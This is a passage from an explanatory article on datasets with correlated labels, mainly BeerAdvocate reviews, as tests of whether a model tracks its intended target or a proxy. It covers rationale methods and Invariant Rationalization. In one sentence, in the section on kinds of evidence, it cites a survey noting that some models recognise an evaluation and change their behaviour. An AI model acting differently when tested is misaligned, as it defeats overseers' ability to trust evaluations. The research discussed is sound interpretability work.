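# Datasets with correlated labels as tests of which target a model has learned

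## Why good accuracy does not show which target a model learned

Some datasets give each example several labels, and these labels tend to be correlated. A model trained to predict one label can end up relying on another and still score well. This makes such datasets useful for interpretability, the effort to work out what a trained model has learned and why it gives its outputs. Researchers can use them to check whether an interpretability method identifies the label the model relies on.

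On the website BeerAdvocate, drinkers write a paragraph about a beer and score its look, smell, taste and feel separately, plus an overall score. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2012) includes a review of a dark Californian ale called Partridge in a Pear Tree. The reviewer praises an "excellent aroma of dark fruit" in one sentence, describes a flavour of brown sugar and molasses in another, and gives the smell 4.5 and the taste 4. Suppose a model is trained on thousands of these reviews to predict the smell score, and it does well on reviews it has never seen. It may have learned to use the remarks about aroma, or it may have learned to use the remarks about flavour and predict a high smell score when the reviewer liked the taste. For this review, both methods would give almost the same smell score.

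The *intended target* is the label or goal that the developers want the model to learn, here the smell score. A *proxy target* is a different one that agrees with it on most of the training data, such as the taste score. A model *tracks* a target when its outputs depend on the evidence for that target and follow that target when the two disagree. *Ambiguous data* are examples on which the two targets give the same answer, and *disagreement inputs* are examples on which they give different answers, such as a beer that smells good but tastes bad. On ambiguous data, any model that matches one target also matches the other, so matching a target does not by itself show that the model tracks it. Many models use the evidence for both targets.

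### How often two correlated labels agree

Simplify the scores to yes or no: does the beer smell good, and does it taste good? Suppose each answer is yes half the time. Code yes as +1 and no as −1. Each label then has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation *r* is just the average of their product, which is +1 when the labels agree and −1 when they don't. If they agree on a share *p* of the examples, then

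*r* = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and so *p* = (1 + *r*)/2.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.635 between pairs of scores in the beer data, which gives *p* = 0.8175. A model that predicts taste perfectly and ignores aroma therefore gets the aroma label right about 82% of the time, compared with 100% for a model that predicts aroma perfectly.

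Eighteen points sounds like a gap that anyone would notice. But developers usually have one model and one score, and 100% is rarely on offer, because people mislabel things. Suppose 10% of the recorded aroma labels are wrong, at random and independently of everything else. The aroma-reader drops to 90%. The taste-reader scores a point when the two labels agree and the record is right, or when they disagree and the record is wrong:

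0.8175 × 0.9 + 0.1825 × 0.1 ≈ 0.754.

A model that learned the right label would therefore score 90%, and one that learned the wrong label would score about 75%. If the difficulty of the task is unknown, a score of 75% alone doesn't show whether the model predicts the wrong label well or the right label only moderately well. The highest correlation that Lei and colleagues report is 0.791, between taste and the overall score, for which the same calculation gives 90% and about 82%.

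It is also generous to assume that a model reads the text perfectly. If remarks about aroma are vague and a model can recover the aroma verdict only 80% of the time, it scores lower, even without label noise, than the 82% of a model that reads taste perfectly. Training that rewards accuracy would then favour taste, the proxy.

This example is only an illustration. Real beer scores run from 0 to 5 stars and can be fractional, so Lei and colleagues measured squared error rather than the share of right answers. The agreement rate also depends on the assumption that each label is yes half the time. If both labels were yes 90% of the time, with the same correlation, they would agree on about 93% of examples, but a model that always answered yes would already get 90%.

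### Why a held-out set inherits the problem

The usual safeguard is to train a model on part of the data and score it on the rest, called the held-out set. This detects memorisation but is much less effective at detecting proxy targets, because the held-out reviews come from the same drinkers on the same website, and smell and taste are as closely correlated in them as in the training reviews.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the point formally. Any two functions whose expected error on the data distribution is at most some small number ε give nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so even a large, new sample from it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The argument applies in full only when the two targets agree almost everywhere. At a correlation of 0.635, the taste-reader makes extra errors and would score lower on a held-out set than a perfect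 aroma-reader, but the developers may not have a perfect aroma-reader to compare it with.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one particular habit. This happened in every application they tried, from medical imaging to language. They distinguish this from a worse problem, in which a model must use the proxy to get the best possible held-out score. Their example is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The ink reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a model that ignored it could have scored worse. Teney, Peyrard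 and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude more generally that, without further assumptions, developers can't use performance on data like the training data to determine which model will work well on other kinds of data.

Choosing between networks by ordinary test accuracy can favor one that learned the wrong target. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined four shapes with four textures and trained small networks to name the shape in images where texture strongly predicted it. One network scored 0.894 on test images that kept the correlation. On images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, it scored 0.056, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, and it named the texture's class for 0.879 of them. Another network of the same design, which trained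 first on images with random textures, scored 0.877 on the correlated test images and 0.812 on the conflicting ones.

Inputs on which the possible targets disagree show which one a model learned, provided that such inputs exist and are labelled correctly. Lee and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on cows standing on grass and camels standing on sand. Sorting by animal and sorting by background both give perfect accuracy, but one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert distinguishes the two. Their method trains a network with several output heads. Each head must fit the training labels, and the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled data must be close to statistically independent of one another. A person then labels the inputs on which the heads differ most. In some of their experiments, a single label was enough to select the better head.

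Both conditions can fail, though. In the simplified beer example, 18% of reviews are disagreement inputs, and anyone can pick them out because drinkers recorded both scores. But most datasets record only one label. If the proxy matches that label perfectly, the dataset contains no disagreement inputs, so someone has to think of the proxy and then build conflicting examples by hand.

Label errors are also concentrated among the examples where the two labels disagree, which are the ones needed to tell the models apart. With the same 10% noise as before, the recorded aroma label differs from the taste label in about 25% of the data, and a third of those examples are there only because somebody recorded the aroma wrongly. On these examples, a perfect aroma-reader scores 67% and a taste-reader scores 0%. If the correlation rises to 0.95, the perfect aroma-reader scores just 19%, because about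 four in five of the apparent disagreements are recording errors. Random errors still leave the two models in the right order, but biased ones may not. If a drinker who loves the taste rounds up the smell score to match, the label moves towards the proxy, and a test built on such labels would score the wrong model higher.

### Four kinds of evidence

Behaviour on disagreement inputs is the most direct evidence. It helps to count both how often the model follows the intended target and how often it follows the proxy, because a model may get these inputs wrong only because they are unusual. The 0.879 in the texture experiment rules out that explanation. The same test works for agents that act in an environment. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *goal misgeneralization* for an agent that does well in training but competently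 pursues an unintended goal in new situations. These tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, points out that two models with identical behaviour may compute it in radically different ways, and that some models can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour.

Rationales and attribution methods both pick out parts of the input. A *rationale* is a short part of the input selected as sufficient for the prediction. In the design that Lei and colleagues proposed, one network picks words from the review and another predicts the score from those words alone. Training penalises wrong predictions, long selections and scattered ones, but uses no labels for which words to pick. If the rationale for a smell score is the sentence about molasses, the prediction relied on the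 wrong sentence. An *attribution method* takes an existing model and scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output, for instance by measuring how sensitive the output is to each word or pixel. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction. Some are even insensitive to the model's own parameters, which is a problem for a method meant to describe the model.

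A third approach is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers a network produces as it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a label from these activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrates this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one type of network, compared with 82.9% when the model had trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word representations that the models started with. In a related comparison, probe accuracy for the same type of network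 fell from about 82% to 61% when the model started with random representations instead.

Probes find only the features that someone thought to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) can find features that nobody specified in advance. An SAE is a network that represents activations using a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has one meaning. It approximates the activations *h* by *Dz*, where *D* is a large dictionary of directions and *z* is a list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero. People or language models then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In the smell model, an SAE might find a feature for flavour words that nobody had thought to test. It might also find features that don't help explain the model's output, since many extracted features may play no causal part in it, according to Barez and colleagues.

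The remaining option is to change the model's internals and watch its output. *Ablation* switches a feature off. If removing everything to do with flavour makes the smell predictions collapse, the model was probably using flavour. *Steering* pushes a feature up or down, typically by adding a multiple of some direction *v* to the activations, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. A common choice for *v* is the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that reading and steering together make a strictly stronger test than either alone, because a direction can carry information about a variable without having any causal effect on what the model does. Interventions can also mislead. A network may store the same information in several places, so that removing one copy changes little. A strong push can disturb several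 features at once, or reach the output by a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence but do not call it an explanation of the mechanism.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what the model used, and *plausible* if it matches what a person would point to. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticises researchers for often conflating the two. Suppose the smell model actually relies on flavour. An explanation that highlights a sentence about dark fruit aromas would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting a sentence about molasses would look like a bug, but developers need to see it because it shows that the model relies on flavour.

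People can't judge by eye whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, they wouldn't need the explanation if they already understood the model. Checking whether explanations make users better at their jobs doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlights content words and would perform better, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides. For similar reasons, they want faithfulness tests to exclude human-provided answers entirely. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language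 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes researchers using various stand-ins, with conclusions that can change from one task or model to the next.

A common assumption in tests of explanation methods fails on correlated labels in particular. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. On ambiguous data, a model that relies on aroma and a model that relies on taste make the same predictions for different reasons. A test that compared them only on that data would penalize a method for correctly giving them different explanations.

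Datasets with several labels offer a way round this. Experimenters can use inputs on which the labels disagree to establish which target a model tracks, hide those inputs, and then check whether an interpretability method reaches the same conclusion. The correct answer comes from the model's behaviour, not from anyone's opinion of what makes a good explanation. Each test should therefore check whether the method identifies the target in use, even when developers hoped for a different one, and whether it does so without labelled disagreement inputs. Anyone who has enough of those can simply score the model on them. Some methods need disagreement inputs but no labels for them, so someone still has to find a beer that smells good and tastes bad, but nobody has to rate it.

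## Beer reviews with the correlation reduced

The beer reviews suit this kind of test particularly well because some are labeled with the aspect each sentence discusses. McAuley and colleagues collected 1,586,259 reviews from BeerAdvocate, in which 33,387 drinkers rated 66,051 beers between 1998 and 2011. Researchers usually call its look and feel ratings *appearance* and *palate*. The corpus is no longer available from its original host because BeerAdvocate asked for its removal, according to Stanford's *Web data* page.

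Good sentence labels were hard to get. McAuley and colleagues first paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to say which aspect each of 9,245 sentences discussed. The workers agreed with the researchers' own labels only about 30% of the time, a Cohen's kappa of 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. These two independently labelled the same 1,000 reviews and reached a kappa of 0.93, which for five aspects means agreement on about 94% of sentences. What a sentence is about is therefore fairly clear, at least to people who know beer. Lei and colleagues used 994 of the labelled reviews as their test set.

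### How closely the ratings move together

Pairs of beer ratings on this website have an average correlation of 0.635, and ratings of some other products are also highly correlated. McAuley and colleagues found averages of 0.66 on RateBeer, a rival site, 0.65 for toys on Amazon and 0.74 for audiobooks. The average for pubs was only 0.29, since a pub with good food tends to get a worse score for price.

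Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019), in *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, report a higher average correlation for the BeerAdvocate reviews, 71.8%. They left out the overall score and converted the stars into positive and negative labels, which may explain some of the difference. They added a second corpus of 140,000 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, whose writers rate service, cleanliness, value, location and room. The average correlation between these ratings is 63.0%, but the most correlated pair reaches 86.5%.

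The correlation caused problems when McAuley and colleagues built a model to sort sentences by aspect. When trained without labelled sentences, the model tended to merge smell and taste into one aspect, so they had to force it to assign at least one sentence per review to each aspect. They also trained simple models to predict each rating from the whole review. The word "skunky" describes a smell, but it was among the strongest signs of a one-star rating for every aspect. When they restricted the text for each rating to the sentences about that aspect, the predictions got 32% worse. Sentences about other aspects also help predict a rating, so training for accuracy pushes a model to use them.

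### Selecting the unusual reviews

Lei and colleagues expected these correlations to confuse their model, so they trained it on a *decorrelated subset*, a part of the data chosen so that its ratings move together less than in the whole. They built a separate subset for each aspect. For smell, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts a review's smell rating from its other four ratings.
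2. Compute how far the prediction is from the actual smell rating in every review.
3. Pick reviews in order of that error, largest first.
4. Stop when the correlation among the picked reviews starts to rise sharply.

A beer rated 4.5 for smell and 4 for everything else has a small error and is left out, but one rated 1.5 for smell with the same other scores is added early. Each subset had 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, roughly 5% of the corpus.

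A simplified calculation shows how much this kind of selection can achieve. Suppose that taste is the only other rating, and that smell *S* and taste *T* follow bell curves with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*. Then *S* = *rT* + *e*, where the error *e* is independent of *T* and has variance 1 − *r*². Keeping only the reviews with the largest errors multiplies the variance of *e* by some factor *v* and leaves *T* as it was, so the new correlation is

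*r*′ = *r* / √(*r*² + *v*(1 − *r*²)).

With *r* = 0.635, keeping the top 5% of errors makes *v* about 5.6 and *r*′ about 0.33. Keeping only the top 1% still gives an *r*′ of about 0.27. Real ratings don't follow a bell curve, and there are four other ratings rather than one, but the estimate is roughly right. In the decorrelated beer data that Antognini and colleagues reused from earlier work, the average correlation is 27.2% and the highest is 29.8%. In the simplified yes-or-no version, two labels with a correlation of 27.2% still agree on about 64% of examples, compared with 82% at the original correlation.

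Lei and colleagues dropped taste from the experiment because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 50% even after selection. They kept appearance, smell and palate. The high correlation for taste is not surprising. Among a group of lager drinkers in *Volatile and Nonvolatile Contributors to Lager Beer Acceptability in High-Flavor-Liking Consumers*, overall liking had a correlation of 0.92 with liking for the flavour, but only 0.45 with liking for the aroma or the colour. If hardly anyone rates a beer's taste very differently from the beer as a whole, there are few such reviews to select. But the experiment therefore left out the aspect with the strongest proxy, where a check on the model would be most useful. Antognini and colleagues note that earlier work on hotels excluded room and value for the same reason.

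The selection also changes the data in other ways. Antognini and colleagues report that the full corpus has about 12.9 positive ratings (three stars or more) for every negative one, while the decorrelated data have about 3.3, and they call the result unrealistic. Reviews in which one aspect's rating is far from the others are rare on the website but make up most of the training set. Some of them describe odd beers, but others are probably mistakes. A drinker who enters 1.5 instead of 4.5 produces the kind of large error that the procedure selects, so it is likely to collect wrong labels along with informative ones.

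The method also works only on proxies that somebody recorded. The regression uses the four other ratings because the website asked for them, but it does not account for the beer's price or the brewery's reputation, which could matter. Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, compared 180,000 RateBeer reviews of 250 Belgian beers with the scores of a trained tasting panel. Price had a correlation of 0.49 with the online scores and 0.19 with the panel's.

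### The generator and the encoder

In Lei and colleagues' model, a network called the *generator* reads the whole review and picks words from it, and a network called the *encoder* predicts the rating from those words. Both are recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and keep a running summary. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1.

The generator assigns each word *t* a probability of being kept, and a random draw then sets *z*ₜ to 1 (keep) or 0 (drop). In the simpler version, the draws are independent given the review. In the recurrent version, each draw also depends on the earlier ones, so the generator can learn to finish a phrase it has started or to avoid picking the same word twice.

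The two parts train together on a single cost. For a review *x* with true rating *y* and a selection *z*, it is

cost = (enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*)² + λ₁ Σ *z*ₜ + λ₂ Σ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|.

The squared term is the prediction error when the encoder receives only the selected words. The λ₁ term penalizes every word kept, and the λ₂ term penalizes every switch between keeping and dropping, which favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and made λ₂ twice as large. At λ₁ = 0.0003, the penalty for a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review is 0.0042, from ten words and two switches. Ten isolated words involve twenty switches, so their penalty is 0.015. This is larger than the mean squared error of Lei and colleagues' best encoder when given full reviews, which was 0.0087, equivalent to an error of a little under half a star.

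The generator's loss has no term for a sentence's topic. If the flavour sentence is no longer than the aroma sentence and predicts the smell rating as well, the loss does not favour selecting the aroma sentence. The choice of training data therefore matters a great deal. Antognini and colleagues report that this model and the baselines did significantly worse when trained on the original, correlated reviews.

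Training the generator is awkward because a word is either in or out, so there is no smooth path along which to adjust the choice. The researchers minimised the expected cost over all the selections that the generator might make. A review of 145 words, about the average length, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible selections, far too many to add up. But the gradient of the expected cost, which gives the direction in which to adjust the generator's parameters θ, can be rewritten as an average:

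∇E[cost] = E[cost × ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*)],

where *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability that the generator assigns to a selection. An average can be estimated from a few samples. For each review, the training program draws some selections, computes what each one costs and adjusts the generator so that expensive selections become less likely relative to cheap ones. The encoder learns from the same samples in the ordinary way. The estimates are noisy, and in the first few passes through the data the rationales were poor. They then improved quickly.

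### Precision of the rationales

Lei and colleagues scored the rationales by *precision*, the share of selected words that fall inside sentences labelled with the target aspect. They compared their model with a support vector machine, here a linear model over single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and with a neural network that uses *attention*, which gives every word a weight and bases its prediction on the weighted average. From each of these two models they took the terms with the largest weights. They made all the models select similar amounts of text.

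| Model | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator, independent draws | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Generator, recurrent | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| Share of text selected | 13–14% | 7% | 7% |

In a review of average length, 7% is about ten words and 14% about twenty. If the five aspects took up equal amounts of text, words picked at random would score 20%, so the support vector machine barely beat chance on smell. The generator beat attention by about 15 points on appearance and palate but only 7 on smell. Making the draws depend on one another added at most 1.5 points.

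Every neural model does worst on palate. The vocabulary may be part of the reason, since McAuley and colleagues found that words like "watery" have large weights for both palate and taste.

Restricting the model to a few words reduced accuracy only slightly. On the decorrelated beer data, Antognini and colleagues reported F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, of 77.1 for the generator–encoder model and 78.2 for a plain network that read the full text.

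### What the precision score measures

Precision compares a rationale with the sentences labelled as discussing an aspect, not with the text the model used to predict the rating. It therefore measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a model that predicts the smell rating relies on flavour, a rationale that correctly picks out the flavour sentence scores zero, and one that picks out the aroma sentence gets a perfect score.

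Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. The attention model's 65.3% on palate could mean that its weights are a bad guide to what the network used, or that the network used sentences about taste and the weights correctly showed this. Both lower the score, but somebody looking for proxy targets needs to tell them apart.

High scores are more informative, at least for the generator–encoder model, because its encoder receives only the selected words. If 95% of those words come from sentences about smell, the prediction must depend mostly on those sentences. In a decorrelated subset, such sentences predict the smell rating better than the rest of the review does, so a high score is decent evidence that the model tracks smell.

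Precision counts all words equally, though, so in a ten-word rationale one stray "awful" from the final sentence could decide the prediction while the other nine words have no effect. It also doesn't measure whether the model found everything relevant, so selecting only the word "aroma" would score 100%. And because the generator reads the whole review, its choice of words can pass information to the encoder even when the words mean nothing.

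Reviews whose smell and taste ratings conflict would show more directly which target a model has learned. The corpus has plenty of such reviews, but Lei and colleagues reported precision instead of results on them.

### The halo effect

All of this assumes that the smell rating is about smell, which may be only partly true. Psychologists call it a *halo effect* when ratings of separate qualities correlate more than the qualities do, typically because a general impression influences all the ratings. Sahoo recounts the early evidence in *Experiments with Multi-component Rating Collaborative Filtering for Improved Recommendation*. The psychologist Edward Thorndike found a correlation of 0.67 between ratings of aviation officers' general ability and their technical ability, though he thought the true figure could not exceed 0.25. Students who liked a teacher's voice also tended to rate the teacher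 as more intelligent, again with a correlation of 0.67.

Film ratings show a similar pattern. Users of Yahoo! Movies scored story, acting, visuals and direction as well as the film overall, and Sahoo found correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 between the four aspects. With the overall score held constant, they fell to between 0.15 and 0.33. For story and acting, which have a correlation of 0.79 with each other and of 0.87 and 0.83 with the overall score, the calculation is

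(0.79 − 0.87 × 0.83) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.83²)) ≈ 0.25.

That suggests a general impression is affecting the ratings, but doesn't prove it. A good film may really have both a good story and good acting, and the overall score reflects both, so holding it constant removes real agreement as well as halo. The influence can also run the other way. In seven experiments by Schneider and coauthors, which the business school IESE describes, just asking people to rate separate dimensions changed their overall ratings.

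Better evidence comes from changing how people give their ratings. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) had online workers rate 50 short restaurant reviews for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. Each task asked for either a single criterion or all five at once, as BeerAdvocate does. The average variance between the scores that one person gave to one text was 0.538 when people rated the criteria separately and 0.338 when they rated them together. For a set of personal profiles, it was 0.558 and 0.404. Some of the difference may arise because the single-criterion tasks ran on different days, and people's standards drift from day to day, which would spread out their scores. But the texts were the same in both conditions, so real links between the qualities can't explain the difference.

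Beer raters probably also let their overall impression affect their subscores. In MoreBeer's *How Common Judging Errors Creep into Organized Beer Evaluations*, a judge reports preferring to settle on the overall score before filling in the subscores. Other people's opinions may also influence raters. Lederrey (2018) found in *When Sheep Shop* that a beer's first online rating affects the ones that follow, and that the effect is still noticeable after 20 or more ratings.

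On the other hand, some of the correlation between smell and taste surely comes from the beer. The 16 trained tasters in the study by Schreurs and colleagues worked under tightly controlled conditions, and their scores for hop aroma and hop taste had a correlation of 0.83. (The same people gave both scores, so a halo could have contributed here as well.)

If a smell rating reflects both the beer's smell and the reviewer's general impression, a model that predicts it as accurately as possible should use evidence of both. One reviewer in the corpus wrote "i would never drink this again". Including this sentence in a smell rationale would lower its precision, but the sentence might correctly explain part of the rating. The label is then something of a proxy for what the developers wanted, and a model can predict it accurately without tracking the beer's smell.

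Decorrelation probably reduces this problem, because it favours reviewers who scored smell differently from the other aspects, and they are the least likely to have based all five scores on one general impression. This halo effect is likely to be strongest in the other 95% of the corpus, which the experiment left out.

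## Beer reviews with the correlation left in

Lei and colleagues selected unusual reviews so that correlated ratings would not mislead their model. Four years later, Chang, Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained on highly correlated reviews. In *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), they called the correlation "a perfect evaluation benchmark" for a method that should ignore irrelevant aspects. A researcher can train a model on reviews in which taste predicts the smell rating well, then use the labelled sentences to check whether the words it selects are about smell.

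### The maximum mutual information criterion

Most rationale methods, including Lei and colleagues' generator and encoder, look for the short piece of text that best predicts the label. The formal version is the *maximum mutual information* criterion. Write *H*(*Y*) for the uncertainty (entropy) about the label *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) for the uncertainty that remains once the selected text *Z* is known. Their mutual information is

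*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*),

and training looks for the selection that makes it as large as possible, within limits on length and scatter.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, give a worked example of how the wrong aspect gets in. Suppose that half of all beers come from a reputable brand. A reputable brand earns a good taste comment with probability 0.9 and, independently, a good smell comment with probability 0.9. Other brands earn bad comments with the same probabilities. The smell rating matches the smell comment 90% of the time, and the taste comment has no effect on it at all. Now take a review with a good taste comment:

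- The brand is reputable with probability 0.9.
- The smell comment is therefore good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- The smell rating is therefore good with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

A model that reads only the taste comment predicts the smell rating correctly 75.6% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that reads the smell comment. The mutual information with the smell rating is about 0.20 bits for the taste comment and about 0.53 bits for the smell comment.

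The criterion still ranks the smell comment higher, so a perfect search would find it, but training is an imperfect search. If the generator happens to start with taste sentences, the encoder learns to use those. A small shift towards smell then makes the predictions worse, because the encoder hasn't yet learned to use words about smell, and training can get stuck. Liu and colleagues call these traps local optima and consider them a serious problem for rationale methods.

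Chang and colleagues construct a worse case, in which even a perfect search would fail. Remarks about smell again predict the smell rating with 90% accuracy. The rating then influences the reviewer's closing verdict on the beer, and the two agree 90% of the time. Remarks about palate match the smell remarks and the verdict when those agree, and are random when they don't. All three kinds of remark predict the smell rating with exactly 90% accuracy, so the remarks about smell score no better on the criterion than the other two.

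### Invariant Rationalization

Chang and colleagues' solution is to compare groups of reviews, which they call *environments*. They assume that smell remarks predict the smell rating equally well in every environment, while the predictive value of other remarks varies. In their example, the share of good smell remarks rises from 50% in one environment to 60% in another. A good smell remark still comes with a good rating 90% of the time. But a good closing verdict now comes with a good rating 92.6% of the time, and a bad verdict with a bad rating only 86.7% of the time. For palate remarks, the figures are 91.2% and 88.3%.

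The selected text should therefore leave nothing for the environment *E* to add:

*H*(*Y* | *Z*, *E*) = *H*(*Y* | *Z*).

To enforce this, the researchers train three networks together. A generator picks the words, one predictor sees only those words, and another predictor sees the words and also which environment the review came from. If the words are about taste, the environment-aware predictor has an advantage, because it can learn how far to trust taste in each environment. If they are about smell, it has none. The generator minimises

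*L*ᵢ + λ *h*(*L*ᵢ − *L*ₑ),

where *L*ᵢ is the loss of the predictor that sees only words, *L*ₑ is the loss of the environment-aware one, and *h* is an increasing function. The second term penalises any selection for which knowing the environment helps.

Chang and colleagues built the environments for the beer data with Lei and colleagues' regression, leaving out the overall score, but trained on the reviews with small regression errors instead of large ones. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors supplied one training environment, and the next quarter supplied the other. Each environment had 5,000 reviews, half positive and half negative. The validation reviews came from the half with the largest errors.

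The bell-curve formula used earlier for the decorrelated subsets gives a rough estimate of the correlation between smell and taste in each part of the data. If the correlation is 0.635 in the whole corpus, it is about 0.98 in the first environment, 0.85 in the second and 0.52 in the validation half. The training data contain hardly any disagreement inputs, which makes this a much harder test than training on ordinary reviews.

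Sorting this way also means that the method's main assumption holds only approximately, because the error depends on the target rating itself. A drinker who enters the wrong smell rating produces a large error, so such mistakes are more common in the second environment than in the first. Even remarks about smell will predict the recorded rating slightly less well there.

Chang and colleagues compared their method with the generator–encoder model and with an earlier three-player model, which adds a network that tries to predict the rating from the words left out. When each model had to select one run of 20 words, the results were as follows:

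| Model | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: precision | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: precision | Palate: accuracy | Palate: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator–encoder | 77.7% | 13.5% | 78.9% | 34.3% | 77.1% | 19.8% |
| Three-player | 82.6% | 15.6% | 83.0% | 35.7% | 79.8% | 20.7% |
| Invariant Rationalization | 81.3% | 58.0% | 81.9% | 42.7% | 80.5% | 44.0% |

The models have similar accuracies, but the precision of their rationales on appearance differs by more than 40 points. Sentences about appearance make up about 18.5% of the text in the labelled reviews, so both older models were less precise than random selection would have been. A developer who chose the appearance model by validation accuracy would have picked the three-player model, even though about five in six of the words it selected came from sentences that weren't about appearance.

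These accuracies come from the less correlated half of the corpus, where relying on other aspects should work less well, but the labels there are still correlated. In the simplified yes-or-no version, labels with a correlation of 0.52 agree on 76% of examples. Based on this rough estimate, 77.7% accuracy would not be surprising for a model that relies mostly on text about something other than appearance.

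The improvement was not uniform. On aroma, more than half of the words that Invariant Rationalization selected still came from other sentences, and the three-player model was slightly better with ten-word rationales (48.9% against 48.2%). On palate, precision fell to 26.5% for 30-word rationales. Chang and colleagues also asked Mechanical Turk workers to guess the aspect from the selected words. The workers guessed best with Invariant Rationalization at every length.

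### Punctuation as a proxy

Chang and colleagues also ran a test in which they controlled the proxy completely. They split 25,000 film reviews into two environments and inserted a comma or a full stop at the start of sentences. The mark matched the review's verdict (a comma for positive, a full stop for negative) 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. They reversed the relationship in the test reviews, so the mark matched only 10% or 30% of the time.

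The generator–encoder model selected the inserted punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews and had a test accuracy of about 72%. Invariant Rationalization never selected the punctuation and had an accuracy of about 87%. A model that relied on punctuation alone would have scored about 20%, so the generator–encoder model must have based most of its predictions on real words. A model that often selects a cue may be using it, but the selection rate doesn't show how much.

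Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) got a less clear result in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, where they inserted punctuation into beer reviews and built the models on BERT, a pretrained language model. Invariant Rationalization selected 40.3% of the inserted marks when predicting aroma and 7.2% when predicting palate. The generator–encoder model selected 97.4% and 55.7%. The result may be less clear partly because the punctuation matched the rating 80% of the time throughout, and comparing environments can expose a proxy only if its reliability differs between them.

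Zhang and colleagues' own method doesn't need environments. It drops selected words one at a time and rewards the selection if this makes the correct label less likely. It selected 37.9% of the marks for aroma and 3.0% for palate, which is only slightly better.

### Minimum conditional dependence

Liu and colleagues object to environments because whoever builds them has to know about the proxies and may miss some. Chang and colleagues say their method can rule out unwanted features without prior knowledge of them, but in the beer experiment they sorted the reviews into environments using the other aspects' ratings. They suggest using beer brands as environments instead, which would not require those ratings.

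Liu and colleagues propose an alternative based on a causal diagram. In their example, arrows run from the brand to both the taste remarks and the smell remarks, and from the smell remarks to the smell rating. The only path from the taste remarks to the rating goes back to the brand and then through the smell remarks, so someone who already knows the smell remarks learns nothing more about the rating from the taste remarks.

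The general concept is *d-separation*. A set of variables *C* d-separates *A* from *B* if it blocks every path between them. It blocks a path in either of two situations:

- The path has a chain (→ *o* →) or a fork (← *o* →) whose middle variable *o* belongs to *C*.
- The path has a collider (→ *o* ←), and neither *o* nor anything that *o* affects belongs to *C*.

If a selection leaves out a direct cause of the label, a single arrow still connects that cause to the label and nothing can block it. So if the selected text d-separates the label from the rest of the review, it must contain every direct cause. Liu and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, provided that the label has no causal effect on any of the text. This gives them the *minimum conditional dependence* criterion, which looks for the selection *Z* that leaves the label and the unselected text as close to independent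 as possible, given *Z*. Full independence would mean that

*P*(*Y* | *Z*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*),

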